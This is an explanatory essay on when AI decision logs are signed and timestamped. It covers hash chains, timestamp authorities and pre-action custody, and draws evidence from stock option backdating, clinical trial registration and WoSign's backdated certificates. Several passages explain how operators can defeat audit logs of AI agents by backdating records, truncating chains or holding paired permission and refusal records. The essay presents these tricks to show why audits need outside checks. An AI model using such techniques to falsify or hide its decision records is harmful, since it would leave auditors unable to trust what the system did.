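# Signing AI decision logs before or after the action: why the timing of attestation matters for audit

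## What a signature shows about when a record was made

Organisations that let an AI system make payments, approve applications or change accounts usually keep a decision log, which records what the system decided or was allowed to do, its inputs, the policy version it applied and the outcome. Auditors and courts consult these logs when something has gone wrong, but the operator (the organisation that runs the system) usually keeps the log too and could have changed it. The common remedy is an attestation, a named party's signed statement that something is true. A digital signature makes later changes to the statement detectable, but it does much less to establish when the party made the statement, which can matter as much as the wording in a dispute about an automated decision.

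Suppose an AI agent that handles customer service for a shop refunds 450 dollars at 14:02:15. A week later an auditor asks who allowed it, and the operator produces a signed record that the current policy permitted the refund. The signature verifies, but it is consistent with at least two histories. In one, the operator's system checked the policy, wrote the record and then released the money. In the other, the agent paid out without any check, someone noticed, and at eight that evening the operator wrote and signed a record with an afternoon time in it. This is backdating, which means giving a record an earlier time than when it was made. Whether the auditor can tell the two histories apart depends on what was done to the record besides signing it.

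### Hashes, signatures and chains

A hash function turns a document of any length into a short string of fixed length, which serves as its fingerprint. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) requires that anyone can compute the function easily and that nobody can feasibly find two different documents with the same fingerprint. With SHA-256, a widely used hash function, the fingerprint is 64 hexadecimal characters long whether the document is one line or a thousand pages. Changing 450 to 460 in the refund record produces a quite different string. Someone who holds only the fingerprint can therefore check later whether a document is the original, even if they have never read it.

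Digital signatures build on this. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Signing software combines the private key with the hash of a message *m* to produce a signature *s*. Anyone can then run the check

$$\text{Verify}(\text{public key}, m, s) \rightarrow \text{valid or invalid}$$

A valid result means that somebody with the private key signed exactly *m*. None of the three inputs is a clock reading. If *m* contains the line "signed at 14:02:11", the signature covers that line just as it covers the amount of the refund, and for both the auditor has only the signer's word. An operator who types 14:02:11 at eight in the evening still gets a valid signature. Barker (2009), in *Recommendation for Digital Signature Timeliness*, written for US federal agencies, says that a signing time inside a message gives no assurance unless there is a separate reason to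 trust it. According to *Agentic process evidence* (2026), a proposal for tying AI coding sessions to the software changes they produce, a valid signature also leaves open whether the claims are true and whether the signer left something out.

If the operator signs each entry separately, it can still drop or reorder entries without spoiling any of the remaining signatures. A hash chain makes that harder, because each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before. Racioppi (2026), in *Mandato*, describes a checkpoint program that sits between an AI agent and its tools and compares every call with a signed authorisation. In slightly simplified notation, its log computes

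$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, r_i)$$

where $r_i$ is the body of the *i*-th record and the double bar means joining two strings end to end. Say the refund is entry 3 of 5. If the operator later alters $r_3$, then $h_3$ comes out differently, and so do $h_4$ and $h_5$, and none of them match the stored values any more. Haber and Stornetta had a paper precedent in mind, the laboratory notebook with numbered, sewn-in pages and no blanks.

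A hash chain alone can't show that its newest entries have been deleted. If the operator of a five-entry log deletes entries 4 and 5, a verifier who recomputes $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$ will find that they all match, because nothing in the first three entries depends on the last two. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening layer for AI agents that design genetic sequences, gives the general rule that every prefix of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. Deleting the newest entries is called a truncation attack, which *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) credits to Ma and Tsudik. The remedy is for someone other than the operator to keep the latest hash and the number of entries. If an outsider has recorded that the log had five entries ending in $h_5$, a three-entry log fails the check. Without such a record, an operator who controls both the log and the signing key can also rewrite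 everything from a chosen entry onward, recompute the later hashes and sign the result.

Chains and signatures let an auditor check integrity, meaning that recorded entries have not changed since someone wrote or anchored them. (An anchor is a copy of a log's fingerprint held by an outside party that vouches for when it received it.) They do not establish completeness, meaning that every relevant event has an entry. If the agent pays a second refund at 14:05 and nothing records it, all the signatures, hashes and anchors still verify. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) gives a short proof of this limit. If two worlds differ only in one unlogged violation, the audited party's signed entries and the checkpoints of those entries are identical in both, so no test on them can distinguish the two worlds. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which anchors agent logs on a public blockchain, explicitly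 lists completeness as a non-goal.

Any measure of completeness needs an expectation from outside the log. Brömme (2026), in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, proposes a simple ratio,

$$C = \frac{M}{N_{\text{expected}}}$$

with *M* the number of expected events for which a validated record exists. If the shop's payment processor lists 40 refunds for the day and the log accounts for 38 of them, *C* is 0.95. Take the expected number from the log itself and the answer is 38 out of 38, since missing records vanish from the denominator too. Even a ratio of 1 is no proof of completeness, because the outside list may have gaps of its own.

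### Two bounds on a record's age

If the time written in a record is only the signer's word, evidence of when the record was made has to come from its connections to events the signer does not control. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, describe the two possible connections. A document must have been made after any unpredictable information it contains came into existence, and before any event it caused that other people observed. If the information appeared at time B and the event happened at time T, the record was made between B and T.

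A photograph of someone holding a newspaper cannot have been taken before that newspaper was published. A randomness beacon can set the same kind of limit for digital records. NIST, the US standards institute, runs one that publishes a new 512-bit value every 60 seconds, each numbered, timestamped, signed and chained to its predecessor. If the refund record contains the value for 14:02:00, nobody can have completed it before 14:02:00. This helps guard against a stock of permissions signed in advance, although the record's wording may be older than the value. It does not prevent backdating, because the beacon supplies old values on request. An operator forging a record at 20:00 can look up the value for 14:02:00 and paste it in.

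Backdating is a problem for T, which has to come from outside. The obvious method is to deposit a copy of the record with a timestamping service that notes when it arrived. Haber and Stornetta listed four problems with this method: the service can read the document, has to store it, may lose it, and may collude with the client over the date. Sending only a hash keeps the document private and removes most of the storage burden. If the service signs the hash together with the time and returns the result, it doesn't need to keep anything. Collusion is still possible, because a dishonest service can sign a false time.

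Their answer was to tie each certificate to its neighbours. The service numbers the requests it receives, and the certificate for the *n*-th request is

$$C_n = (n,\, t_n,\, id_n,\, y_n;\, L_n), \qquad L_n = (t_{n-1},\, id_{n-1},\, y_{n-1},\, H(L_{n-1}))$$

where *t* is the time, *id* the client, *y* the hash that the client submitted and *L* the linking information, which carries the previous client's details forward. Once the next request has come in, the service also tells each client who made it. Now suppose the service agrees, at eight in the evening, to help the shop claim a time of 14:02. The certificates that it issued just after 14:02 are already in other customers' hands, and they contain the hashes of whatever really arrived at that moment. To slip the refund record in, the forgers would need a collision in the hash function, which is infeasible. Or they could invent a whole run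 of later clients and certificates, long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger. Haber and Stornetta acknowledged that second possibility. The scheme also needs at least some clients to keep their certificates, and it places a document only between the previous request and the next, so a quiet service gives a vague time.

Bayer and his co-authors made one piece of outside evidence cover many documents. Their service hashes documents together in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs until one value remains. It publishes that value, for instance in a newspaper advertisement that libraries will keep on microfilm. To prove that a document was one of *N* in the batch, its owner needs the document and about $\log_2 N$ neighbouring hashes, or about 20 for a million documents. Batching makes the time less precise, since a daily advertisement gives a T that may be most of a day late.

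Current proposals for agent logs, including Racioppi's, mostly use a simpler arrangement, the timestamp authority of the internet standard RFC 3161. Under *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001), the client hashes the record and sends the authority the hash, the name of the hash function and, optionally, a random number used once. The authority adds the time and a unique serial number, signs the bundle and returns it as a token. The client checks that the token contains the right hash and any random number it sent. The protocol does not link different customers' timestamps, so the reliability of the date depends on the authority's honesty, the accuracy of its clock and the secrecy of its key.

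A token for the refund record shows only that a certain 64-character hash existed by a certain time. The standard forbids the authority to examine the hash beyond checking its length, and the token does not identify the client. An operator could therefore obtain correctly dated tokens for two records at 14:02:12, one permitting the refund and one refusing it, and later produce whichever record suits it.

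### Working the refund example

Suppose the record contains the beacon value for 14:02:00, so B is 14:02:00, and the operator sends its hash to a timestamp authority with the day's other records at 17:30. The record was made at some point in those three hours and 28 minutes. The refund happened at 14:02:15, so the record could have been made in the 15 seconds before it or the nearly three and a half hours after it. Although every signature is valid and both bounds are true, the evidence doesn't show whether the record or the refund came first.

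If the timestamp is 14:02:12 instead, the record existed before the money moved at 14:02:15. This is evidence that the decision came before its effect, which is called precedence. It depends on how early T is, not on B, so the interval between anchors matters a lot in practice. Racioppi's design seals batches of records at periodic checkpoints, and Racioppi concedes that an operator could suppress entries before the next checkpoint. With hourly checkpoints, T for the refund might be 15:00, which would leave the order of the record and the refund as uncertain as it was when T was 17:30.

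The conclusion also depends on an independent time for the refund, such as the payment processor's. If 14:02:15 comes from the operator's own log, the agent may have issued the refund at 14:01:40, and a record containing the 14:02:00 beacon value would then have been made after the refund it supposedly authorised.

Then there are the clocks. Let *R* be the refund's time, *a* the largest error of the timestamp authority's clock and *d* that of the processor's clock. The record certainly came first only if

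$$R - T > a + d$$

*SoK* (Heinzl and Nissl, 2026), a review of how intrusion detectors use timestamps, gives the same condition for ordering any two events by clock readings. The gap in the example is three seconds. *Policy Requirements for Time-Stamping Authorities (TSAs)* (Pinkas, Pope and Ross, 2003) sets a baseline accuracy of one second or better. If the processor's clock is equally good, the errors add up to two seconds at most and the order holds. If the processor can guarantee only five seconds, the errors could add up to six and the order is uncertain. Heinzl and Nissl cite a 2007 study that found larger errors than that. Of about 8,000 web servers, only about 74% were within ten seconds of a reference clock. Web servers from 2007 are a poor guide to payment processors now, but an auditor who relies on a three-second gap should ask for the error figures for both clocks.

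Haber and Stornetta noticed a way to rely less on clocks. They wrote that if time can pass between making a document and stamping it, a timestamp is evidence only against backdating. If the stamping is part of the event itself, the timestamp is also evidence against postdating. Their example was a telephone switch that cannot process a call without linking information from the previous call. For the refund, the processor could reject any request that does not carry a receipt for the authorising record. Recent draft internet standards develop this idea in several forms.

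### Records before, during and after the action

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a draft logging format for AI agents, requires every record to carry a label for its phase. A pre-execution record is made before the action and can support the claim that someone, or some rule, authorised it beforehand. A concurrent record belongs to a long-running action whose outcome is still unknown, such as a batch of several hundred refunds. A post-execution record documents what happened but cannot prove that any policy check existed before the action ran. These distinctions are sensible, but the software that writes the record also writes the label. The draft makes a false label a violation of the format, which helps an honest developer but gives an auditor no way to test the label. An outside timestamp would provide that test, but the format makes it optional and recommends it only at the higher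 of its trust levels.

A post-hoc signature is put on a decision record after the action has taken effect. It can still be useful evidence. Haber and Stornetta described documents as "tamper-unpredictable" if nobody has the motive or the knowledge to falsify them at the time of stamping. If the shop anchors all its records at 17:30 every day and the customer's complaint arrives on Thursday, the operator cannot have tailored Monday's record to the complaint. This helps considerably in many disputes, but it helps little if the operator noticed the bad refund at 14:10 on Monday and so had time to change the record before it was anchored.

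A pre-action custody record states who authorised an action and under which policy. It must be fixed before the action and held where the acting party cannot change it. Existing designs often meet only one of these two requirements.

Many agents' own processes write logs as a by-product of acting. If the process crashes between acting and logging, or an attacker has taken it over, the trace is missing or false just when someone needs it. *Janus* (Arslan, 2026) describes a system that first stores the decision in a signed hash chain and holds the payment until the entry is safely on disk, though one of its two interfaces relies on the client program to cooperate. But the operator keeps both the chain and the key, and Arslan excludes from the system's scope the case where a key holder writes a consistent false history. Arslan has designed a way to anchor the chain externally but has not yet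 built it. Outsiders therefore have to take the operator's word that the records came first, even though the operator may have excellent grounds for believing it.

*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026), a draft that expired in October 2026, describes the reverse case. A custodian with no financial or operational interest in the agent's behaviour holds an append-only sequence of records and must not show different versions of it to different people. Each record has separate fields for when the action finished, when the operator's software captured it and when the custodian admitted it. Only the admission time comes from someone other than the operator, and it falls after the action by design. The custodian can therefore protect the refund record from later editing but cannot show that the permission came before the money moved.

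With both ingredients, the refund would go differently. At 14:02:10 the operator's system sends the custodian a record naming the agent, the amount, the order, the policy version and whoever authorised the refund. The custodian stores it and returns a receipt at 14:02:12. The system releases the payment only after it gets the receipt. Custody also lets an auditor catch an operator who prepares a permission and a refusal together, if the auditor asks the custodian for the agent's whole sequence of records instead of accepting the one the operator chose. A timestamp alone cannot do this. Waiting for the receipt also matters because a system that acts first can crash before it records anything. *No Decision Without a Record* measures a service that withholds every approval until the record is in durable storage.

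At 14:02:12, though, no refund has been made yet. The record shows only an authorisation. The processor may then have rejected the payment, or the agent may have sent 540 dollars. To learn what happened, the auditor needs a later record, preferably the processor's.

Early custody also does not make the decision right. Emirdag's definition of evidence excludes the correctness, legality and commercial merit of the recorded action, and Arslan's experiments with a lending agent show how a faithful record can be based on a bad input. Janus checks the amount that the agent declares, so if a model reads 4,000 in a request for 40,000, every check applies to 4,000. In two stress runs in which a stand-in approved every application, Janus stopped every loan whose declared amount broke the lending limit, 20 in one run and 21 in the other. It still paid out four loans in one run and three in the other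 where the declared amount was lower than what the applicant had asked for, and each of those approvals was logged before the money went out.

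## Stock option grants and clinical trials: what earlier records changed

In principle, an early record in someone else's hands limits what an operator can later claim. Two fields outside AI provide evidence on what happens when people have to record things earlier. In August 2002 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, cut the time executives had to report new stock options from as much as thirteen months to two business days. From about 2000, medical researchers increasingly had to register the aims of their trials in public databases. Researchers have compared results before and after both changes, and the evidence is much stronger for stock options than for trials.

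### Grant dates chosen with hindsight

A stock option gives its holder the right to buy a share later at a fixed exercise price. Companies usually set that price equal to the share price on the grant date, so that the option starts with no built-in gain. Suppose a company grants its chief executive 100,000 options on a day when the share costs 40 dollars. Someone notices that it cost 30 dollars three weeks earlier and writes that date on the grant instead. The exercise price becomes 30 dollars, and the hidden gain is

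$$100{,}000 \times (40 - 30) = 1{,}000{,}000 \text{ dollars}$$

On paper, the executive received ordinary options on a day when the share price happened to be low. Every signature on the grant may be genuine, just as the signatures were genuine on the certificates that WoSign, a certificate authority, issued with false dates.

The company could have granted options at 30 dollars openly, but the accounting rules of the time would have made it book the million dollars as an expense, and it might also have lost a tax deduction. *Does backdating explain the stock price pattern around executive stock option grants?* (Heron and Lie, 2006) describes the SEC's complaint against Peregrine Systems. The SEC alleged that an administrator there looked back over the months between board meetings, found the day with the lowest share price and declared it the grant date. According to the SEC, Peregrine understated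 its expenses by about 90 million dollars.

Before such cases became widely known, Lie (2004), in *On the timing of CEO stock option awards*, found signs of backdating in share prices. Lie collected 5,977 grants by large US companies to their chief executives from 1992 to 2002 and calculated abnormal returns around each one. An abnormal return is the part of a share's gain or loss that a standard model does not predict from market-wide movements. For the 1,668 grants that clearly followed no yearly schedule, the average abnormal return was about −3% over the thirty trading days before the grant, about +2% over the first ten days afterwards, and almost another 2% over the next twenty. The official dates therefore tended to come after shares had fallen relative to the market and before they rose. Grants made at about the same date each year, which leave less room to choose the date, showed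 a much weaker pattern, with roughly −1% before and +1% after.

Earlier researchers had explained dips like this without false dates. Executives might time their grants to come just before good news, or hold the good news back until after the grant. Lie tested the other part of the return, which the model predicts from the market as a whole. An executive may know that next week's earnings will please investors, but is much less likely to know where the whole market is heading. For each grant, Lie drew five random dates for the same company, between one and six months away, and compared the real date with them. The market-driven return was unusually low in the two days before unscheduled grants and unusually high in the two days after, with p-values of 0.002 and 0.003. Either executives could forecast the market to within days or someone had picked at least some of the dates afterwards. For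 grants within one day of the previous year's date, which left little room to choose, Lie found no significant market effect.

Lie could not rule out that insiders forecast short-term market movements. The method also detects backdating only across many grants, and Lie notes that proving it in an individual case is hard and perhaps impossible. The same limit would apply to an auditor who found a suspicious pattern across thousands of log entries but had to decide about one refund.

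### What the two-day rule did

Before 29 August 2002, an executive could report a grant on a form due 45 days after the end of the company's financial year. If the year ended in December, a January grant could go unreported until mid-February of the next year. Under the new rule, the executive had to report the grant within two business days, and the SEC made the report public a day later. The date the SEC received the report is the latest the record could have been made, and it comes from outside the company, like the time T in the refund example. The rule moved T closer to the claimed grant date but did not require anyone to record a grant before making it.

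A reporting deadline should have removed most of the pattern if executives had been choosing grant dates with hindsight, but made little difference if they had been timing grants or news with real foresight. Most of the pattern did disappear at large companies. Heron and Lie compared these companies' unscheduled grants from January 2000 up to the rule with those from the rule until November 2004. The average abnormal return in the five trading days after a grant fell from 2.52% to 0.56%, and the return over the grant day and the five days before it went from −2.44% to −0.34%. Smaller companies still showed a gain of 2.29% in the five days after a grant under the new rule, but the study has no matching earlier figures for them, so the size of any change is unknown.

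Other things besides the rule changed around 2002. Enron and WorldCom had just collapsed, the internet bubble had burst, and investors were watching executives more closely. Heron and Lie accept that these changes may have contributed. To separate their effects from the rule's, they grouped the grants made under the new rule by the number of trading days between the grant date and the report to the SEC.

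| Reported after | Grants | Abnormal return, 30 days up to and including the grant | Abnormal return, 30 days after the grant |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| At most 1 day | 670 | −0.35% | +0.27% |
| 2 days | 1,857 | −1.18% | +1.85% |
| 3 days | 546 | −1.81% | +2.57% |
| More than 3 days | 663 | −3.14% | +7.31% |

Neither figure in the first row differs significantly from zero. General nervousness after Enron would not explain why the pattern grows with the delay.

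The table needs some care, though, because executives chose when to report, and those with no wish to backdate may also have filed promptly. The delay is also counted from the claimed date, so anyone who claims a date ten days back appears to file late. Backdating may therefore have caused some of the late reports, rather than the delay making backdating possible. The timing of the unusual returns is more persuasive evidence. For grants reported on the second day, these returns fell mainly on the grant day and the day after. For those reported on the third day, they fell on the grant day and the two days after. This is roughly what one would expect if executives looked back over the few days available and chose the one with the lowest share price. A small rise on the third day after grants reported on the second does not fit this pattern, because the report had already been filed. Heron and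 Lie suggest that some investors bought the shares on seeing the report, though with so many averages to test, the rise could also be chance.

Returns measure how much money the chosen dates were worth, not how many dates were false. Heron and Lie (2009), in *What Fraction of Stock Option Grants to Top Executives Have Been Backdated*, estimate the second quantity with a simple argument. If nobody manipulates the dates, the return in the 20 days after a grant should be lower than the return in the 20 days up to it about half the time. Suppose that a fraction *p* of grants have manipulated dates, and that these always show a higher return afterwards. Then lower returns come only from half of the remaining grants. Writing *q* for the share of grants with a lower return afterwards,

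$$q = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1 - 2q$$

If 38.5% of grants show a lower return afterwards, an estimated 23% had manipulated dates. To check the "half the time" assumption, the same comparison was run on random dates for the same companies, and 48% of the differences were positive.

Their data cover 39,888 grants at 7,774 companies from 1996 to 2005. Among unscheduled grants priced at the market price on the claimed day, they estimate that companies manipulated 23.0% before the rule and 10.0% after it. Under the rule, the estimate was 7.0% for grants that executives reported on time and 19.9% for late ones, which made up nearly a quarter of the total. The method also counts other tricks, such as granting options just before good news, but these seem to have been rare, since the estimate for grants reported within a day was only 0.3%.

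The deadline therefore did a lot to curb backdating, even though many people missed it and those who met it could still choose a date from the previous two days. How well a similar deadline would work for AI decision logs depends on how quickly hindsight becomes valuable. A share price usually takes days or weeks to move far enough to make a false date worthwhile. But a shop can learn within a minute that its agent has paid a refund it should have refused, and a two-day deadline for anchoring the log would give the shop plenty of time to write a more flattering record.

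### Heart trials before and after registration

Clinical trials offer a different kind of choice. A trial of a heart drug may measure deaths, heart attacks, strokes, blood pressure and a good deal more. Suppose the drug does nothing, the researchers measure ten independent outcomes, and each has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant benefit by luck. The chance that at least one does is

$$1 - 0.975^{10} \approx 0.22$$

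Researchers who choose a trial's main outcome after seeing the results can pick one that succeeded by chance and present it as what the trial was designed to test. If they name a single main outcome beforehand, the probability that an ineffective treatment appears to succeed by chance stays at 2.5%. Trial registries publish a dated record of that choice.

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published in 2000 or later, 2 (8%) did. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones. Twelve of the later trials showed a significant benefit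 on some other cardiovascular measure, so researchers might have reported success in almost half of them if they had not declared a main outcome.

Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations. Newer trials might have compared drugs with effective treatments instead of placebos, but the share using placebos was 60% before 2000 and 64% after. Industry funding, which was common among the later trials, and journals' preference for positive results would both be expected to push results towards success. Kaplan and Irvin accepted improvements in ordinary heart care as a possible alternative explanation, because better care makes it harder for any new treatment to show an extra benefit. The institute had also become more involved in running the trials. They made no causal claim, and the data could hardly have supported one, since there were only 55 trials and registration coincided exactly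 with the year of publication.

Kaplan and Irvin counted a trial as registered if it was registered before publication, which may be years after the trial began. In their table, 12 of the 25 later trials started before 1997, the year of the law that created the registry, so those 12 cannot have been registered before they started. Their researchers may still have registered them before seeing any results, which is the timing that matters for hindsight, but the study does not show whether they did.

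Larger samples show much smaller differences. Odutayo, Emdin and colleagues (2017), in *Association between trial registration and positive study findings*, examined 1,122 trials published in December 2012 across all fields of medicine. They found positive results in 52.1% of registered trials and 60.9% of unregistered ones. After adjustment for size, funding and several design features, registered trials were 0.87 times as likely to be positive. The ratio was almost the same for trials registered around the start (0.87) and trials registered later (0.88). If early registration were what restrained researchers, the first group should have had fewer positive results, so this finding makes it harder to use clinical trials as proof that timing matters.

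A trial registered two months after it started counts as late, although nobody may have known anything about the results by then. In *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates*, Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues (2016) used a more useful cutoff, the date when a trial finished collecting data on its main outcome. Of the 225 registered trials in their sample, 142 had registered late, 54 of them after that date. Trials that registered after the cutoff or not at all tended to report larger benefits. Their odds ratios were on average 0.84 times those of the other trials, where lower means a more favourable result for the treatment. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.71 to 1.01, so the difference just missed statistical significance. This is weak evidence, though in the direction the hindsight argument predicts.

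### Switched outcomes that anyone could have found

One reason for such modest effects may be that an early record has no effect unless somebody compares it with the published result. In late 2015 a team at Oxford did so for every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, report that 58 of the 67 trials had discrepancies that called for a correction. Of the outcomes named in advance, the articles correctly reported 76% of the 97 main ones and 55% of the secondary ones. The articles also included 365 new outcomes without declaring them as new.

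The team applied the CONSORT reporting guidelines, which let researchers change their outcomes if they disclose and explain the change, so it counted any declared change as correct. It did not judge whether each undeclared change made a treatment look better, so 58 is not a count of misleading trials. Goldacre and colleagues cite a 2015 review that covered eight earlier studies of this question, in which the switches favoured significant results in about half of the trials.

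The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* published none. The *New England Journal* argued that interested readers could compare the article with the registry entry and the protocol themselves. They could, but each comparison took the team one to seven hours. For one trial, the team found three different lists of planned outcomes from the same period, two in registries and one in a protocol, and a researcher with several early lists can later point to whichever fits best.

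Software has since made the comparison cheap. Ying, Ninan and colleagues (2026), in *An automated approach to improve clinical trial registration*, used language models to compare the outcomes that 150 trials had registered in advance with those in their latest registry entries. Of the planned outcomes, 19.7% were missing from the latest entries, and 34.2% of the outcomes in those entries were new. Measured against human reviewers, the models found 96.1% of the missing outcomes and 97.9% of the added ones. The comparison cost between $0.13 and $1.80 per trial, depending on the model.

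Easy comparison doesn't help much if the record is vague. Human reviewers in the same study checked 538 outcomes registered in advance and judged only 12.8% to be completely defined. One trial planned to count patients with "no radiographic progression" in their spines after 104 weeks, but the entry gave no cutoff for progression, so the researchers could have chosen one later without contradicting it. A refund policy that allows "reasonable exceptions" gives an operator the same freedom, however early a custodian receives it. Auditors have similar freedom in their own work, and can limit it by deciding, before they read the logs, which claim they will test.

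### The argument as a likelihood ratio

Backdated options and switched outcomes both depend on choosing after the result is known. A small calculation shows how much that choice can matter to an auditor. The numbers are invented for illustration. An auditor thinks it equally likely that an operator is honest or dishonest, and then sees a compliant record, meaning one in which the agent's action fits the recorded policy. By Bayes' rule,

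$$\frac{P(\text{honest} \mid \text{compliant})}{P(\text{dishonest} \mid \text{compliant})} = \frac{P(\text{honest})}{P(\text{dishonest})} \times \frac{P(\text{compliant} \mid \text{honest})}{P(\text{compliant} \mid \text{dishonest})}$$

Suppose an honest operator produces a compliant record 95% of the time. A dishonest operator that writes its record after the action can nearly always find a policy version that fits, so it produces one 90% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, so a compliant record raises the auditor's belief that the operator is honest from 50% to only about 51%. Suppose instead that the dishonest operator had to deposit one of five policy versions beforehand, and only one of the five will fit what the agent later does. It then succeeds 20% of the time, the ratio is 4.75, and the auditor's belief rises from 50% to about 83%.

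Nearly all of the difference comes from the 20%, which assumes that the operator has no idea which version it will need. If the operator can guess correctly 60% of the time, the auditor's belief falls to 61%. With two possible versions instead of five, blind guessing succeeds half the time and the belief is 66%. If the policy is so vague that it fits anything, a compliant record is not evidence.

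The calculation also assumes that the operator can deposit only one version. If it deposits all five versions in different places and later produces the one that fits, it always has a compliant record. The auditor's belief should then fall slightly, to 49%, because honest operators sometimes lack one. The remedy, as with the paired permission and refusal, is to require the whole sequence of records from one custodian.

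The 95% for honest operators may be too high when they have to commit early, since they sometimes change a policy for good reasons, just as researchers change outcomes. If the figure were 70%, the auditor's belief that the operator is honest would be 78%, still far above 51%. The auditor's initial belief matters more. If it is only 10%, seeing the early record raises it to 35%, even with the 95% figure.

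So far the auditor has personally compared the policy with the action. Often people rely instead on nobody having reported a mismatch. Suppose only 40% of mismatches are reported, about the share of the Oxford team's letters that the journals published. Then 98% of honest operators and 68% of dishonest ones have no reported mismatch, so the absence of a report raises the belief that an operator is honest to only 59%.

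The assumption most likely to fail for AI agents is that the operator cannot control the outcome. A company cannot decide what its shares will cost next week, and researchers who run a trial properly cannot decide which outcome will improve, but the shop may well be able to decide what its agent does. If a manager plans an improper refund to a friend, the manager can deposit a policy at 14:02:10 that permits the refund and have the agent pay it at 14:02:15. The operator then has the right version without guessing, and the auditor's belief is back at about 51%. Early recording is much more useful against an operator that did not foresee what its agent would do and wants to cover for it later. For the planned refund, the auditor would do better to ask who changed the policy that afternoon and why.

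## WoSign's certificates: valid signatures with false dates

Like the companies that backdated stock options, WoSign put false dates on documents, but its documents were cryptographically signed, and every signature verified. The case is unusually well documented because Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, investigated it publicly in 2016, working largely from certificates that anyone could inspect.

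### A ban that relied on the signer's date

A certificate authority (CA) checks that an applicant controls a domain name, then signs a certificate linking a public key to that domain. Browsers verify the CA's signature before they trust the key. Each certificate also has a "not before" date, when it becomes valid, and a "not after" date, when it expires. Mozilla's *WoSign and StartCom*, the main report of the investigation, explains that the CA chooses both dates and that the cryptography does not tie them to the time of signing.

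CAs hash a certificate before they sign it, and many used a hash function called SHA-1 that was no longer secure. Industry rules banned new SHA-1 certificates starting on 1 January 2016. Browsers enforced the ban by rejecting any SHA-1 certificate whose "not before" date was on or after that day. If a CA signed a SHA-1 certificate in March 2016 but dated it December 2015, the certificate would pass the check.

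Some customers had good reason to want such a certificate. Worldpay, a payment processor with old card terminals, had missed the deadline and asked for an exception in February 2016. After a public discussion, the browser makers reluctantly let another CA, Symantec, issue the certificates Worldpay needed, on the understanding that Symantec's next audit report would record the breach. A CA willing to backdate could serve such customers without asking for an exception, and its audit report would not record the breach.

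### Sixty-two certificates from one Sunday

WoSign made some of its SHA-1 certificates from a template that gave them all the same expiry time in December 2016. Mozilla's *CA/WoSign Issues*, a running list of the CA's failures, counts 939 of these. Nearly all had "not before" dates on Chinese working days, mostly within office hours and with a visible dip at lunch, so employees had probably approved them by hand. The main exception was a group of 62 certificates dated Sunday 20 December 2015, with times scattered across all 24 hours. Mozilla thought it much more likely that WoSign had made them in 2016, or in a few cases on the last day of 2015, than that its staff had worked around the clock that Sunday.

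This evidence is circumstantial, but six of the 62 certificates contained stronger evidence. They were a premium type that got special treatment in Google's Chrome browser only with a signed certificate timestamp (SCT), a dated receipt from a public log of certificates. WoSign had embedded the receipts in the certificates, so it must have signed each certificate after the log issued the receipt. The certificate for my.xbniao.com was dated 20 December but contained a receipt from 18 January. The gap ranged from 10 to 28 days across the six certificates. WoSign had issued 898 certificates of this type with embedded receipts, and the gap was no more than 51 hours in all the others.

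Three of the six receipts were from 31 December, when SHA-1 was still allowed, so those certificates would have been permitted even with their true dates. There was therefore strict proof that WoSign had evaded the ban for only three of the 62 certificates.

In June 2016 a researcher changed one parameter in a request to an automated service run by StartCom, another CA, and received two SHA-1 certificates from WoSign backdated to 20 December 2015. This suggests that someone had hard-coded the date in the software. It was also unclear why StartCom's service could reach WoSign's systems. Mozilla established that WoSign had bought StartCom in November 2015 without disclosing it.

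The most telling case involved Tyro, an Australian payment processor. Its old SHA-1 certificate expired on 7 June 2016. A day later, a new one from StartCom, which Tyro had never used before, appeared in a public log with a "not before" date of 20 December 2015. StartCom's website had been closed for an upgrade on that date. The certificate also combined StartCom's old issuing authority, a new style of serial number and the fixed expiry time from WoSign's template. Mozilla found that combination in only one other StartCom certificate, also for Tyro. For the date to be genuine, Tyro would have had to order the certificate about six months early, from an unfamiliar supplier whose website was closed, and leave it unused until the old one expired.

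### Denial, admission and sanctions

On 16 September 2016, WoSign (2016) reported that it had wrongly issued only eight SHA-1 certificates after the deadline, and blamed software bugs. Outsiders already had proof of all eight, because six had embedded receipts and the researcher had obtained the other two. WoSign described 47 others as "normal SHA-1 orders".

Mozilla published the Tyro evidence ten days later. On 7 October WoSign admitted to backdating 64 certificates. According to Markham's summary of the admission for Mozilla, *WoSign* (2016), the company had issued some of them deliberately through a pathway created for backdating, and bugs had triggered the same pathway for others. WoSign's chief executive, Richard Wang, had approved the Tyro certificates and would lose his job.

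Browser makers wanted to reject new certificates from both CAs without breaking every website that already had one. Mozilla's *Distrusting New WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (2016) set a cut-off of 21 October 2016, based on each certificate's "not before" date. WoSign had falsified that same field, so Mozilla threatened to remove both CAs immediately and permanently if anyone discovered more backdating. It also stopped accepting audits from Ernst & Young's Hong Kong office, which had missed several of WoSign's other problems.

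Chrome used the same cut-off but, according to Whalley's *Distrusting WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (2016), trusted older certificates only if they complied with Chrome's logging policy or belonged to a listed customer. Google's *Final removal of trust in WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (2017) ended these exceptions. Apple at first relied only on evidence from outside the certificates. According to its *Lists of available trusted root certificates in watchOS*, existing certificates from one WoSign authority stayed trusted only if they had appeared in public logs by 19 September 2016. Apple then used the certificates' own "not before" date for its wider block.

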